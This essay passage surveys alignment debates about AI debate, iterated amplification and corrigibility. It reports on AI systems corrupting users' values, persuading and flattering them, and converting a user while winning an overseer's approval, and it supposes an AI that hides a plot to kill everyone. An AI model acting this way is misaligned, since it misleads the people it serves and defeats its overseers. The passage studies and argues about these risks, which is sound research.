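If there are a million equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, Bob can replace up to 10,000 answers. Alice can't rely on one decisive intuition, because Bob will replace it, so she needs enough separate support to win no matter which answers he replaces. Unlike a vote, this requirement can guard against a mistake that everyone shares, provided the mistake affects few enough questions.

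A commenter pointed out that a debate may fail to settle a question about a narrow subject. The commenter's example is a debate about one particular computer program, in which the debaters can use a perfect source of answers about whether any program will eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of the source's answers bear on that program, so Bob can replace all of those, and Alice can't prove anything that she couldn't have proved without the source. The same might happen with *w*, because questions about the value of future people are a very small part of what people ordinarily ask, and Bob could replace every relevant answer. The debate would reach no false conclusion about *w*, but the donor would still have to choose a charity.

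Hilton and Irving acknowledge that the result depends on which questions count towards *ε*. People may be right about 99% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer the discussion towards strange questions that mostly fall in the other 1%. The limit on Bob could apply to the questions that debaters ask, which would leave Alice more answers to work with. But the designers would have to assume that people are right about nearly all of those strange questions. Dai doubted this when he suggested that human judgement works only in a small region.

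The commenter also asked how to measure *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers. One suggestion was to compare answers with those from teams that have more expertise and time, which can sometimes be better. This could work for the cost of a vaccine, but a larger team may share the donor's mistake about *w*. The other suggestion was to raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The respondent conceded that this "isn't amazing", since it would set *ε* by how much caution the developers can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

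## Could a helpful AI corrupt the values of the people it serves?

Protecting the overseer during training doesn't protect the people who later use the finished AI. They may spend years taking its advice, arguing with it and using things it invents. In the second of his two December 2018 posts, Dai warned that this could lead to value corruption, damage to a person's values by outside influences such as manipulation, novel options or sudden power. He thought AI safety researchers had neglected two problems. An AI could corrupt its users' values by accident while trying to help them, and AIs loyal to someone else could do it on purpose.

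### Harm from an AI that means well

Part of the danger is that an AI could give people not only sudden power but also options that parts of their minds can't resist, such as much stronger versions of today's addictive games. Dai accepted that new technology would do some of this anyway, but he expected AI to speed up the technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it. Shah illustrated the worry with a world in which everyone takes pleasant drugs without side effects. People there would probably never check whether this was what they had wanted.

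An AI can also do harm by trying to understand its user. If it searches for whatever a person likes most, it may in effect be searching for mistakes in that person's values. Even a sincere AI could make the kind of persuasive but wrong argument that Dai feared, perhaps because the user asked for help with a moral question.

Suppose the donor in the charity case asks for the most convincing argument about *w*, the weight of a future person's life, and the AI drafts 100 arguments. How convincing she finds each one depends on its soundness plus an error caused by her blind spots. If soundness and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, the most convincing argument will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations sounder than a typical one, and its error will also be about 1.8 standard deviations above average. If error has twice the standard deviation of soundness, the most convincing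 argument will be only about 1.1 standard deviations sounder, and its error will be about 4.5 above average, measured in standard deviations of soundness. It will still be sounder on average than an argument picked at random, but most of its extra persuasiveness will come from the donor's blind spots.

One commenter thought a capable AI would avoid corrupting its user's values. The commenter reasoned that Dai didn't want his values corrupted, so an AI aligned with him would try not to corrupt them, and a superintelligent AI would foresee the danger at least as well as he had. Dai replied that other people may not share his concern, and that their AIs might then take no more care than they do. He wasn't sure that even he would be safe, because his AI might face choices it couldn't make alone and not know how to ask him about them without influencing his answer. If it was too cautious, it would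 do nothing or settle for poor options that seemed safe, but if it wasn't cautious enough, it might corrupt his values while trying hard not to.

The commenter's reasoning works well against crude harms. A participant in a later discussion imagined an AI that injects its user with heroin because it predicts that the user will then want more, but an AI that understood people would know not to do this. The commenter's reasoning works less well against moral arguments, because the donor wants to change her mind if an argument is sound, and the AI may be unable to tell whether this one is.

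It may also become hard to say what counts as corruption. Another writer pointed out that AI will inevitably influence the people who live alongside it, so every year it gets harder to tell what they would have valued without it.

### Manipulation on purpose

Dai expected a world with many AIs, some loyal to other people and some to nobody. Their owners would have a strong incentive to use them to change other people's values, even if the victims lost more than the owners gained. Well-meaning people could be tempted too. Dai admitted he might be willing to manipulate someone whose values were very likely wrong, such as a person who cared only about the glory of their god, especially if that person was trying to do the same to him.

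He thought attack would be easier than defence because an attack's success is easy to measure. An attacker only has to check whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in the attacker's interest, and an AI can learn from these results. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information or discussion, and it's unclear how to teach an AI to do that. A person could refuse all outside contact, but this would have to include friends, who might be repeating what some AI told them, and it would end most of the person's moral development.

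Dai saw another asymmetry, between people with simple values and people whose values are complex and uncertain. The economist who is certain that *w* = 0 can tell her AI to block any message that might raise *w*, a goal as easy to measure as the attacker's. A donor who thinks *w* could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1 can't use this defence, because she wants to hear good arguments. Dai concluded that people who think their values are simple, and unaligned AIs with simple goals, would have a large advantage in a contest over values.

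### Is this really a problem about values?

Shah agreed that deliberate manipulation was a real problem, but he grouped it with the other things that competing superintelligent AIs might do to each other's owners, much as countries today risk nuclear war. He didn't see why value corruption deserved special attention. He preferred to avoid such a contest altogether. That would be mainly a matter of governance, and he thought it would be very hard.

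Dai answered that superintelligent AIs might be very good at cooperating. For example, they might merge into a single system in a way each side could verify, which could prevent most conflicts. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand, and Dai expected people with complex values and moral uncertainty to be the weaker side. In *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Shah called this plausible but wasn't confident either way.

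Shah is right that an enforceable ban on manipulation would help, whatever the theory behind it. But a ban on corrupting people's values would be harder to enforce than a ban on war. A country knows when it has lost a war, but people whose values have changed may approve of the result and so not complain.

### How well does AI persuade people?

Dai had no experiments on capable chatbots to draw on, but researchers have since run large ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

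The researchers also tested whether an AI can learn to persuade from this simple measurement. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 percentage points. One small model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

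This supports Dai's claim that attackers can learn from an easy measure of success. It gives less support to his idea of an AI that searches for each person's weak points, because giving the models information about the individual added only 0.4 points. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. However, when the researchers told a model to make things up, it was no more persuasive, so the inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims.

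In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But when the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how many claims it can fit into a conversation.

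Most of AI's persuasive effect fades over time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months later, and AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Effects on behaviour also faded. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. These results mostly come from one or a few conversations, though, and consulting an AI every day might renew the effect each time it starts to fade.

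### Changing an opinion without changing a value

Political opinions depend on both facts and values, so a person's opinion can change while their values stay the same. Suppose a donor has *w* = 0.15 and believes that her gift would save 10 living children through the malaria charity or 50 future people through the pandemic charity. She chooses the malaria charity, since 50 × 0.15 is 7.5, which is less than 10. If an AI convinces her that the pandemic charity would save 100 people, the figure rises to 15 and she switches. An experimenter would record a complete change of mind, even though her *w* is still 0.15.

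Much of the persuasion in these experiments probably worked like this. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions and found that telling them to provide facts and evidence was most effective. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than just telling them to be persuasive. This is mildly reassuring about values, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers never asked participants about their values separately.

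Persuasion can also help people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, one in which it talked people into them, and one in which it changed people's moral stances. Someone who gives up a false conspiracy theory after seeing good evidence has changed a great deal without being corrupted.

### Flattery and moral judgement

An AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) is probably the clearest current example of Dai's accidental problem, because developers train chatbots partly on what users like. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models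 took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. In another experiment, telling people whether a reply came from an AI or a human did not significantly change its influence on these judgements.

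These results are closer to Dai's worry than opinions about policy are, because the participants were judging their own conduct. But a participant may only have been convinced that he didn't hurt anyone, while still believing that people who hurt their friends should apologise. In the two experiments that used imagined conflicts, the comparison reply told people they were in the wrong, so the difference between the groups includes the effect of criticism as well as flattery.

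Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by including a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined than those with the neutral one to take personal problems to the AI relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70).

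The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and showed no loss of intellectual humility. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. This suggests that the effect Cheng and colleagues found depends partly on what they compared flattery with. Users may still seek out flattery, since 54.6% of the 500 people who tried all three chatbots most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

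Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and receives only true information. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a chatbot that chooses examples to fit the user's theory instead of picking them at random. Suppose a machine prints whole numbers at random, but a user thinks there is a 50% chance that it prints only even ones. The chatbot shows the user ten numbers that the machine really printed, all even. If the user assumes that the chatbot picked them at random, each one doubles the odds in favour of the theory. After ten, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the user is 99.9% sure of something false. In an accompanying experiment, 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident in their theories by 5.4 points on average, a small effect.

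Reducing a chatbot's sycophancy can make it more helpful. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot for problem-solving tasks and took a quiz before and after. Those who used the less sycophantic chatbot replaced more of their wrong beliefs with neutral or correct ones.

### Moral advice in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand moral judgements to an AI in everyday life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgements to the AI, so that its values could override theirs.

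Severe cases, in which a user systematically left moral questions to Claude, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave a confident verdict, which they rarely disputed.

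Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements in 1.5 million conversations, which suggests a rate below about two in a million for cases that the method can detect. However, it can detect a case only if the user shows some awareness of the harm in the same conversation. The most successful corruption would therefore be the hardest to find, because someone whose values have changed completely has nothing to regret.

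Users' ratings also miss some of these harms. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with the potential for distortion received above-average ratings, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included expressions of regret. Training an AI on such ratings would therefore discourage the harms that users notice but might encourage the ones they don't. Sharma and colleagues found that one model Anthropic had trained to predict good answers neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged replies of this kind.

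Much of what the classifiers flagged may have been good advice, because they measured only whether users handed over a judgement. For example, a woman who asks whether her partner's behaviour is abusive may learn something true that helps her act on her own values. The researchers acknowledge this and compare such reliance to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which creates a potential for harm but often does good. In the rated conversations, the potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the models, the users or which users chose to leave ratings.

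### Is defence harder than attack?

People are poor at detecting false claims during a conversation. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also made people feel they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did.

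An AI that checks facts could do much better. In the 2025 study, an automated checker's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. So when a dispute is about facts, a defender can also learn from an easy measure, which greatly weakens Dai's first asymmetry. The asymmetry remains strong for *w*, which has no agreed set of correct answers.

Warning users about sycophancy helps to some extent. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who reason perfectly but start out unsure how sycophantic their chatbot is, and who learn about the chatbot and the disputed question at the same time. These users become confident in a false belief much less often than simulated users who have never considered that their chatbot might be sycophantic, but sycophancy still makes such errors more common. Real people reason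 less well, so a warning may protect them less.

The evidence on Dai's second asymmetry is mixed. Among participants in the 2026 experiments who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Holding the opposite opinion therefore does little to protect someone who agrees to talk. But the experiments included only volunteers, so they didn't test Dai's closed-minded person, who refuses to talk. If the main advantage of simple values is that they lead people to refuse to listen, anyone can get the same protection by refusing, though a person who wants to keep learning gives up more by doing so.

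In a later discussion, one participant hoped that a personal AI could screen incoming arguments, perhaps by warning its user that a letter was one-sided and that equally persuasive replies existed. A second participant answered that bad replies can be persuasive too, so the AI could attach this warning to every letter, and if the user read the replies, their own AI might end up convincing them of something false. Friends might also stop sending arguments for fear of what the AI would do with them. The second participant also expected some groups to reward members who ask AI to make their faith unshakeable. The first replied that fashions in belief change, so people who compete for status would have reason to keep their values flexible.

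The two also disagreed about how much this matters. The first guessed that failures of alignment were about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future. If the risk from alignment is 10%, the risk from persuasion is then 0.1%. The second thought the ratio was between one and five. The first participant reasoned that three things must all happen: people must choose to use AI for persuasion, defence must fail or go unused, and the damage must be great enough to be existential. The combined probability is 0.1% if each has a 10% chance given the ones before it, and 12.5% if each has a 50% chance. The experiments make the first two conditions more believable than they were in 2018. They offer much less support for the third, since most of the persuasion they measured had worn off within a year.

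## Does iterated amplification solve these problems or pass them to its humans?

Dai and Christiano disagreed early on about whether an AI is at fault when its user comes to believe bad philosophy. Dai argued that an AI "clearly can't be considered benign" if it leads its human controller to false philosophical conclusions, especially about what the controller values, whether through its own advice or by letting another AI's misleading messages through. Dai asked how Christiano hoped to show that a particular AI would avoid this. Nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to write a test for it, so Christiano might have to presume an AI benign until somebody showed otherwise.

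Christiano replied that an AI that lets such messages through was benign, because by "malign" he meant actively working towards something bad. A window is benign, he said, but it won't protect you from a sight that drives you crazy. People can also make a mess of their own deliberation with or without AI. He mainly wanted to avoid forcing them to deliberate before they were ready, and he expected a benign AI to preserve its user's option to think about hard questions later.

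Christiano's last point is a substantial claim, though this may look like a disagreement over a word. If people with such an AI can safely put off philosophy, iterated amplification may do little harm by leaving the hard questions to its humans.

### The case for putting philosophy off

In another early thread, a researcher working on AI control challenged the old view that people must settle many philosophical questions before anyone builds advanced AI. That view assumed that the AI would lock in its builders' current answers. The researcher tentatively expected philosophical errors to do only modest damage in total over the next "subjective century", and believed more firmly that metaphilosophy and AI control are separate problems.

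Shah gave a fuller version in a 2018 discussion with Dai. He shared Christiano's intuition that people who no longer have to worry about food, shelter or disease could deliberate for a long time and make progress. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who are secure and have enough time can make philosophical progress.
2. A corrigible AI, which keeps people informed and in control, will keep them secure and help them think.
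3. Nothing irreversible will happen in the meantime.
4. Therefore the AI doesn't have to solve philosophy itself.

The argument requires fairly little of the AI. In the charity case, the AI would not need to know *w*, the weight of a future person's life relative to a living person's. It could protect the donor and her money, find her the best arguments, and wait. But if she takes ten years to settle *w*, the malaria charity will not save the children it could have saved this year. Either the AI would have to be powerful enough to save them some other way, or the donor would have to act before she has an answer.

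### A superintelligent messiah

Zhu attacked the argument with a story in 2018. He first compared a corrigible AI to a messiah who is extraordinarily wise and charismatic and sincerely wants to help his followers. The messiah listens to criticism, explains his plans openly and helps people understand what they want. He never has to force anyone, because they want to follow him. But he might suggest that they all drink cyanide, and they might agree. Zhu expected a corrigible superintelligence to improve human life enormously and still waste most of the good that the future could have contained. He didn't expect it to lead people to mass suicide.

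In the story, researchers finish a corrigible AI just before humanity would have destroyed itself. The AI ends the conflict, cures diseases and lets people move their minds into a virtual world. Ninety per cent of humanity soon lives there. These people ask for better and better experiences, and within a few years all of them have chosen to spend eternity in bliss, each as a Buddha on a lotus throne.

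The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks the AI to help wild animals that are suffering. The AI admits that the people in the virtual world would have wanted this if they had thought about it. But they never did, and they would now strongly disapprove of any interruption, so the AI acts on what they approve of rather than what they value. The philosopher eventually gets the animals rescued, but the AI also runs quintillions of simulations of tortured minds to learn how to keep everyone else blissful.

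The people in this story have security, time and a helpful AI, which is everything the case for deferral requires, but they use their time for something else. Their choice is also irreversible in practice, since nobody in bliss wants to reconsider it.

Zhu argued that a person can end up almost anywhere by following suggestions they would enthusiastically endorse one at a time. If someone would gladly accept any one of ten suggestions each month, there are 10^12 possible sequences in a year. Zhu thought most of the possible outcomes were undesirable. He suggested defining a person as sufficiently metaphilosophically competent if following a series of such suggestions is actually good for them. However, the arithmetic doesn't show how many sequences end badly, and people already follow one suggestion after another from their friends.

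One critic asked why the people in the story choose so much worse than we would, when they have had far more time to think, have increased their intelligence and have shared huge amounts of knowledge. The complaint is fair, because the story depends on all of them overlooking animal suffering, which many people already worry about. Zhu answered that the outcome depends on who gains power. He thought good ideas usually spread from reasonable people to a few powerful people who listen to them, then to other powerful people, and finally to everyone else. If AI makes one group much more powerful than the rest, and that group ignores reasonable people, the ideas may never spread.

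The critic also objected that a civilisation without AI could end up the same way by gradually inventing new technology. Zhu agreed, and expected this by default if one ideology gained decisive control. So his story is better evidence against trusting comfortable people to reflect than against corrigible AI in particular.

### What does approval leave out?

Zhu had originally claimed that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. The critic pointed out that an approval-directed AI chooses the action that a person rates most highly when shown it now, not the one that would raise its ratings later. Zhu withdrew the claim, but he still thought that current approval leaves too much undetermined. An AI with a suicide bomber's values might win approval at every step and slowly turn its operator into a suicide bomber. The critic answered that an instruction to take the action with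 the highest expected rating leaves nothing undetermined.

The critic was right about the instruction, but the rating can still leave out something important. Another participant imagined a user who asks an AI to help him survive. The AI works out that churches provide support in hard times, and converts him to a religion. The overseer sees this as religious education and approves. The AI has followed its instructions exactly and is sincerely trying to help, but many people would call this manipulation. No objective standard separates manipulation from education, so the overseer has to make that distinction and may do it badly.

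A commenter whom Zhu addressed as Ryan thought that corrigibility would still help greatly. If a corrigible messiah poisons a few followers, the others can tell him to stop, and he will. Ryan thought safety would then depend mostly on the human's metaphilosophical competence rather than the AI's. He suggested keeping the AI only slightly superhuman, restricting it to narrow tasks and having it explain its plans.

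Zhu agreed with nearly all of this and revised his post. He now thought that limiting an AI's power could reduce the risk of manipulation. But he found it hard to imagine an AI that understands people well enough to be corrigible and is superhuman at engineering or strategy without also being superhumanly persuasive. Both accepted that people controlling a very powerful tool could settle into a poor outcome because they lacked philosophical sophistication.

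### Who has to want the answers?

Shah's version of the argument covers some of this, because he assumed that people want to solve the problem. He described two extreme worlds. In one, the AI's operators agree that metaphilosophy is hard and needs solving, and a well-motivated AI is probably enough. In the other, they don't agree, and Shah was "very pessimistic" that the AI would help anyway. An AI that learns its goals from these operators would probably learn that metaphilosophy doesn't need solving.

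The economist who is certain that *w* = 0 lives in the second world. Her AI can offer to examine her principle with her, but she will decline, and a corrigible AI will respect that.

Shah concluded that this was a problem of social coordination rather than AI design, and he was weakly optimistic that people would solve it. Dai asked why the same optimism didn't make alignment research less urgent, since people could also coordinate to delay AI until that research was finished. Shah replied that halting AI meant interfering with a process already under way, whereas norms for using advanced AI were not yet settled. He also thought people accept limits more easily if the limits apply only later, so someone who expects to own a hovercar soon may not mind waiting longer to visit Mars.

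Dai asked whether anyone, before AI development began, should have expected humanity to agree not to start it. The comparison supports his point, because people could have committed their future selves to not starting it and didn't.

Dai imagined a user who says he wants to discover his true values by some method and asks an AI to help. If moral truth exists, a philosophically capable AI could predict whether the method would lead him to it, and warn him if it wouldn't. If the AI only serves his preferences about how his values change, it may check only whether he really wants to use the method. Christiano answered that he had never meant "want" so narrowly. He thought an assistant makes a mistake if it fails to mention a consideration that would completely change the user's mind.

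This is a sensible standard, but an AI can meet it only if it can recognise such considerations. When the subject is *w*, that takes philosophical skill, and deferral was supposed to mean that the AI wouldn't need much of it.

### Decisions that can't wait

The claim that nothing irreversible will happen is harder to defend than it looks. Shah proposed that the AI get approval before doing anything people would find crazy. Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions have a large or irreversible impact before it knows what matters. For example, a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might think people should spend all their resources on preventing space colonisation, and so see every year of ordinary life as an irreversible loss.

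Shah said he meant something more like continuing the status quo. Another participant, TurnTrout, thought designers could define impact without knowing the true values. The AI would measure how much an action changes its ability to achieve many different goals, including random ones, and avoid actions that change it a lot. TurnTrout reported experiments in which this worked. This method is a good way to stop an AI from doing something drastic, but it gives less guidance when doing nothing is also drastic.

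Christiano himself listed several decisions of this kind in 2018, while discussing what "alignment" should cover:

- An AI might miss an opportunity to trade that disappears once it becomes too powerful.
- It might meet a competitor with different values and have to choose between a compromise that its user would later regret and a costly conflict.
- It might be unsure which computations are conscious, but run risky simulations to keep up with rivals.
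- Somebody might credibly threaten to blow up the world unless the AI hands something over.

He didn't count any of these as alignment problems, because people would face them even if no one built an AI. That seems a fair way to divide up research. But an aligned AI could get any of them wrong before its user had finished thinking, so they are counterexamples to the claim that philosophical questions can always be left for later.

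The danger grows the longer philosophy takes. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai thought it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years, and that this was not very different strategically from needing thousands or millions. The difference seems large unless the world also becomes much safer. For a 90% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake, the risk each year must be about 0.1% or less over a century and about one in ten million over a million years.

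A commenter suggested that a pretty good future, full of happy people, might need much less philosophy than the best possible future. Dai thought there was a significant chance of this but didn't think anyone should rely on it. Shah asked why we don't already face risks like the ones that can't be ignored while an AI is still learning to reason well. We do face some, but nobody today has to settle the terms of a permanent compromise between superintelligent AIs.

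### Users, overseers and companies

In early 2019, Shah responded to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* by saying he was most optimistic about corrigible AI combined with enough overseers who care about getting philosophy right. He expected this to "just work", though he was very uncertain. He thought such overseers would worry about value drift, since many researchers already do, and would tell their AI to be careful.

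Dai asked why the overseers' caution would matter. If companies compete for customers, their AIs will have to do what users want, so the users must be careful too. Suppose one company's AI refuses to provide a very addictive virtual world until its user has thought about it for a year, and a rival's AI provides it immediately. The rival will probably gain customers. The companies could all agree to be paternalistic, but then someone might leak the technology or reinvent it.

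Dai saw a different danger in having AIs answer to overseers or their companies instead of users. The "tremendous power" this would give them could corrupt them. The cautious choice might be to put nobody in that position, but he didn't know how to do that without other drawbacks. Shah agreed that this was a problem, though he hoped that most power would remain with the overseers. Users might hurt themselves, but wider governance would stop them from badly hurting everyone else.

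Both arrangements still need competent humans. If users are in charge, many people must resist tempting offers from competing companies. If overseers are in charge, far fewer people need good judgement, but each has more opportunity to abuse power, and there may be nobody who can correct them. The experiments with leaders in Switzerland, in which people with more followers and more options behaved more selfishly, give some reason to take Dai's concern seriously.

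Dai also repeated his worry that an AI's questions could corrupt the person who answers them, even if everyone is cautious. Shah suggested that the AI could postpone dangerous questions until it and the user had developed a theory of value corruption. That would work only if the decisions that depend on the answers could wait too.

### The people who train the AI and the people it serves

Christiano separated two jobs that humans do in iterated amplification. Overseers help train the AI to reason corrigibly, because nobody understands corrigible reasoning well enough to write it down. If research such as MIRI's succeeded, engineers might not need humans for this job. Users do the second job, because the finished AI tries to help them get what they really want, and only they can supply those preferences. A company can select and train its overseers, but it can't do the same with the members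 of the public who use its AI.

Their failures therefore have different effects. An overseer's failures can break intent alignment, because they can teach the AI to try to do something other than help. Christiano thought that designers had to deal with this, partly by training the overseers and partly by using them in ways that tolerate their remaining weaknesses. A user's failures leave intent alignment intact, since an AI can sincerely try to help someone who is wrong. These invented examples show the difference:

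| Human failure | Effect on intent alignment |
|---|---|
| An overseer rewards flattering answers | Breaks it if the AI learns to seek approval instead of helping |
| A misleading argument makes an overseer stop cooperating | Breaks it if the AI learns from the overseer's later answers |
| An overseer favours the company over the user | Breaks it for the user, though the AI may be aligned with the company |
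| An overseer is wrong about *w* but trains the AI to ask users for their own view | Leaves it intact |
| A user is wrong about *w* and acts on it | Leaves it intact |
| A user refuses to hear counterarguments | Leaves it intact |

An AI can also make moral errors and still be intent-aligned. Dai asked about an AI that generally understands its user but doesn't realise he would object to simulating minds that suffer. Christiano classed this as a moral error by an AI that is still trying to do what the user wants. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is different, because it knows the user would object and hides the plot for that reason.

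Some cases are harder to classify as failures of competence or motivation. Dai described a case in which a perfect imitation of a well-meaning human can consult a superintelligent question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks a question that leads the machine to pursue something destructive. Shah saw this as a failure of competence, because the imitation never wanted the result. Dai thought it was also a failure of motivation, because the system as a whole had stopped trying to do what its operator wanted.

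Shah then said that he wouldn't apply the distinction to a system with several agents. Dai pointed out that HCH, the tree of copies, also has several agents, so the distinction might not apply to iterated amplification either. Christiano was willing to apply it, and judged the combined system unaligned in any situation where the human would ask such a question. On his account, well-meaning carelessness can break intent alignment if it occurs inside the system, though a user's carelessness usually doesn't.

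Iterated amplification can't work unless it copes with its overseers' failures, but it leaves most of the philosophical problem to its users. Christiano didn't dismiss this remaining problem, and thought it plausible that changes within a single generation could shift people's values a long way. He rated work on value corruption as about ten times worse than work on alignment, but explained that he was comparing their cost-effectiveness, not how much value was at risk.

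### Does corrigibility still correct itself?

Dai noticed that Christiano's original argument that corrigibility reinforces itself mentions only one human, who trains the AI, corrects it and supplies the preferences it tries to learn. Dai asked whom the AI obeys if the overseer and the user are different people, and whether the argument still works in that case.

Christiano pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains a system to answer questions, and an agent can then serve a customer, Alice, by asking this system how to be corrigible to her. The agent helps Alice because the engineer wants it to. Christiano expected the result to be imperfect because engineers' motives are imperfect, much as with other technology.

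Dai replied that this was a much weaker kind of corrigibility. The AI wouldn't give Alice its source code or help her hack into a bank. "Corrigible" originally described an agent that doesn't resist when its operators try to modify it or shut it down, and Google would not let Alice do either. Dai suggested calling the AI "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" instead.

A simple model shows how much of the original argument survives. Let *e* be the gap between what the AI does for Alice and what the overseer wants it to do for her. Let *d* be the gap between what the overseer wants for Alice and what she wants, and *c* the gap between what she wants now and what she would want after careful reflection. The distance between the AI's behaviour and Alice's considered wishes is then at most

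*e* + *d* + *c*.

Suppose *e* starts at 1 and each round of correction halves it. After ten rounds it is about 0.001. But if *d* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.5, the total can still be about 0.7, no matter how many more rounds follow.

Christiano's argument gives a good reason to expect *e* to shrink. If the overseer sincerely wants Alice to get what she wants, *d* is small, and the AI has a reason to keep learning about her. If the overseer mainly wants her to keep using the product, the AI will get better at keeping her using it. The argument gives no reason to expect *c* to shrink unless Alice wants to reflect or the overseer wants to help her reflect. Christiano later became less convinced that corrigibility was the right way to describe how the copies interact inside amplification, though he still thought it described the finished AI's behaviour well.

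### Problems with checkable answers

Even if the overseers are excellent and the users are eager to think, the AI might speed up other work more than philosophy. In the messiah discussion, the critic treated uneven progress as a separate problem from alignment, but another participant replied that a solution to alignment might cause it. If iterated amplification makes some kinds of research easier than others, its designers are already influencing which kinds of progress come first.

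Dai expressed this worry in December 2018 with an analogy to complexity classes, which group problems by how quickly the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the problem. P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, such as sorting a list. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one takes very long. For example, finding a group of numbers from a list of 30 that adds up to exactly 1,000 could mean searching through about a billion possible groups, but checking a given group takes at most 29 additions.

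PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is whether the first player in a game of limited length can force a win. If the opponent has ten possible replies at each of six turns, a complete strategy must cover a million lines of play. The polynomial hierarchy lies between NP and PSPACE, and its levels correspond roughly to games with a fixed number of turns.

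Dai feared that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up work that resembles problems low in this hierarchy. That would be bad if philosophical progress lies mostly higher up or outside it, or if nobody knows how to state philosophical questions as problems of this kind. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares mathematics to NP, because a reader can check a proof, and suggests that philosophy has a much higher complexity. Dai was comparing an aligned AI with no AI, and he accepted that such an AI could still be much better than only unaligned AI.

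*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* formally analyzes which complexity classes various training schemes could reach with ideal models, assuming a human who can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing beyond it. A basic form of amplification reaches PSPACE. A stronger form, in which people can pass each other labels that stand for text too long to read, reaches every problem a computer can solve in finite time. These results concern what such a human could safely train a model to do, so the models might still need an impractical amount of time.

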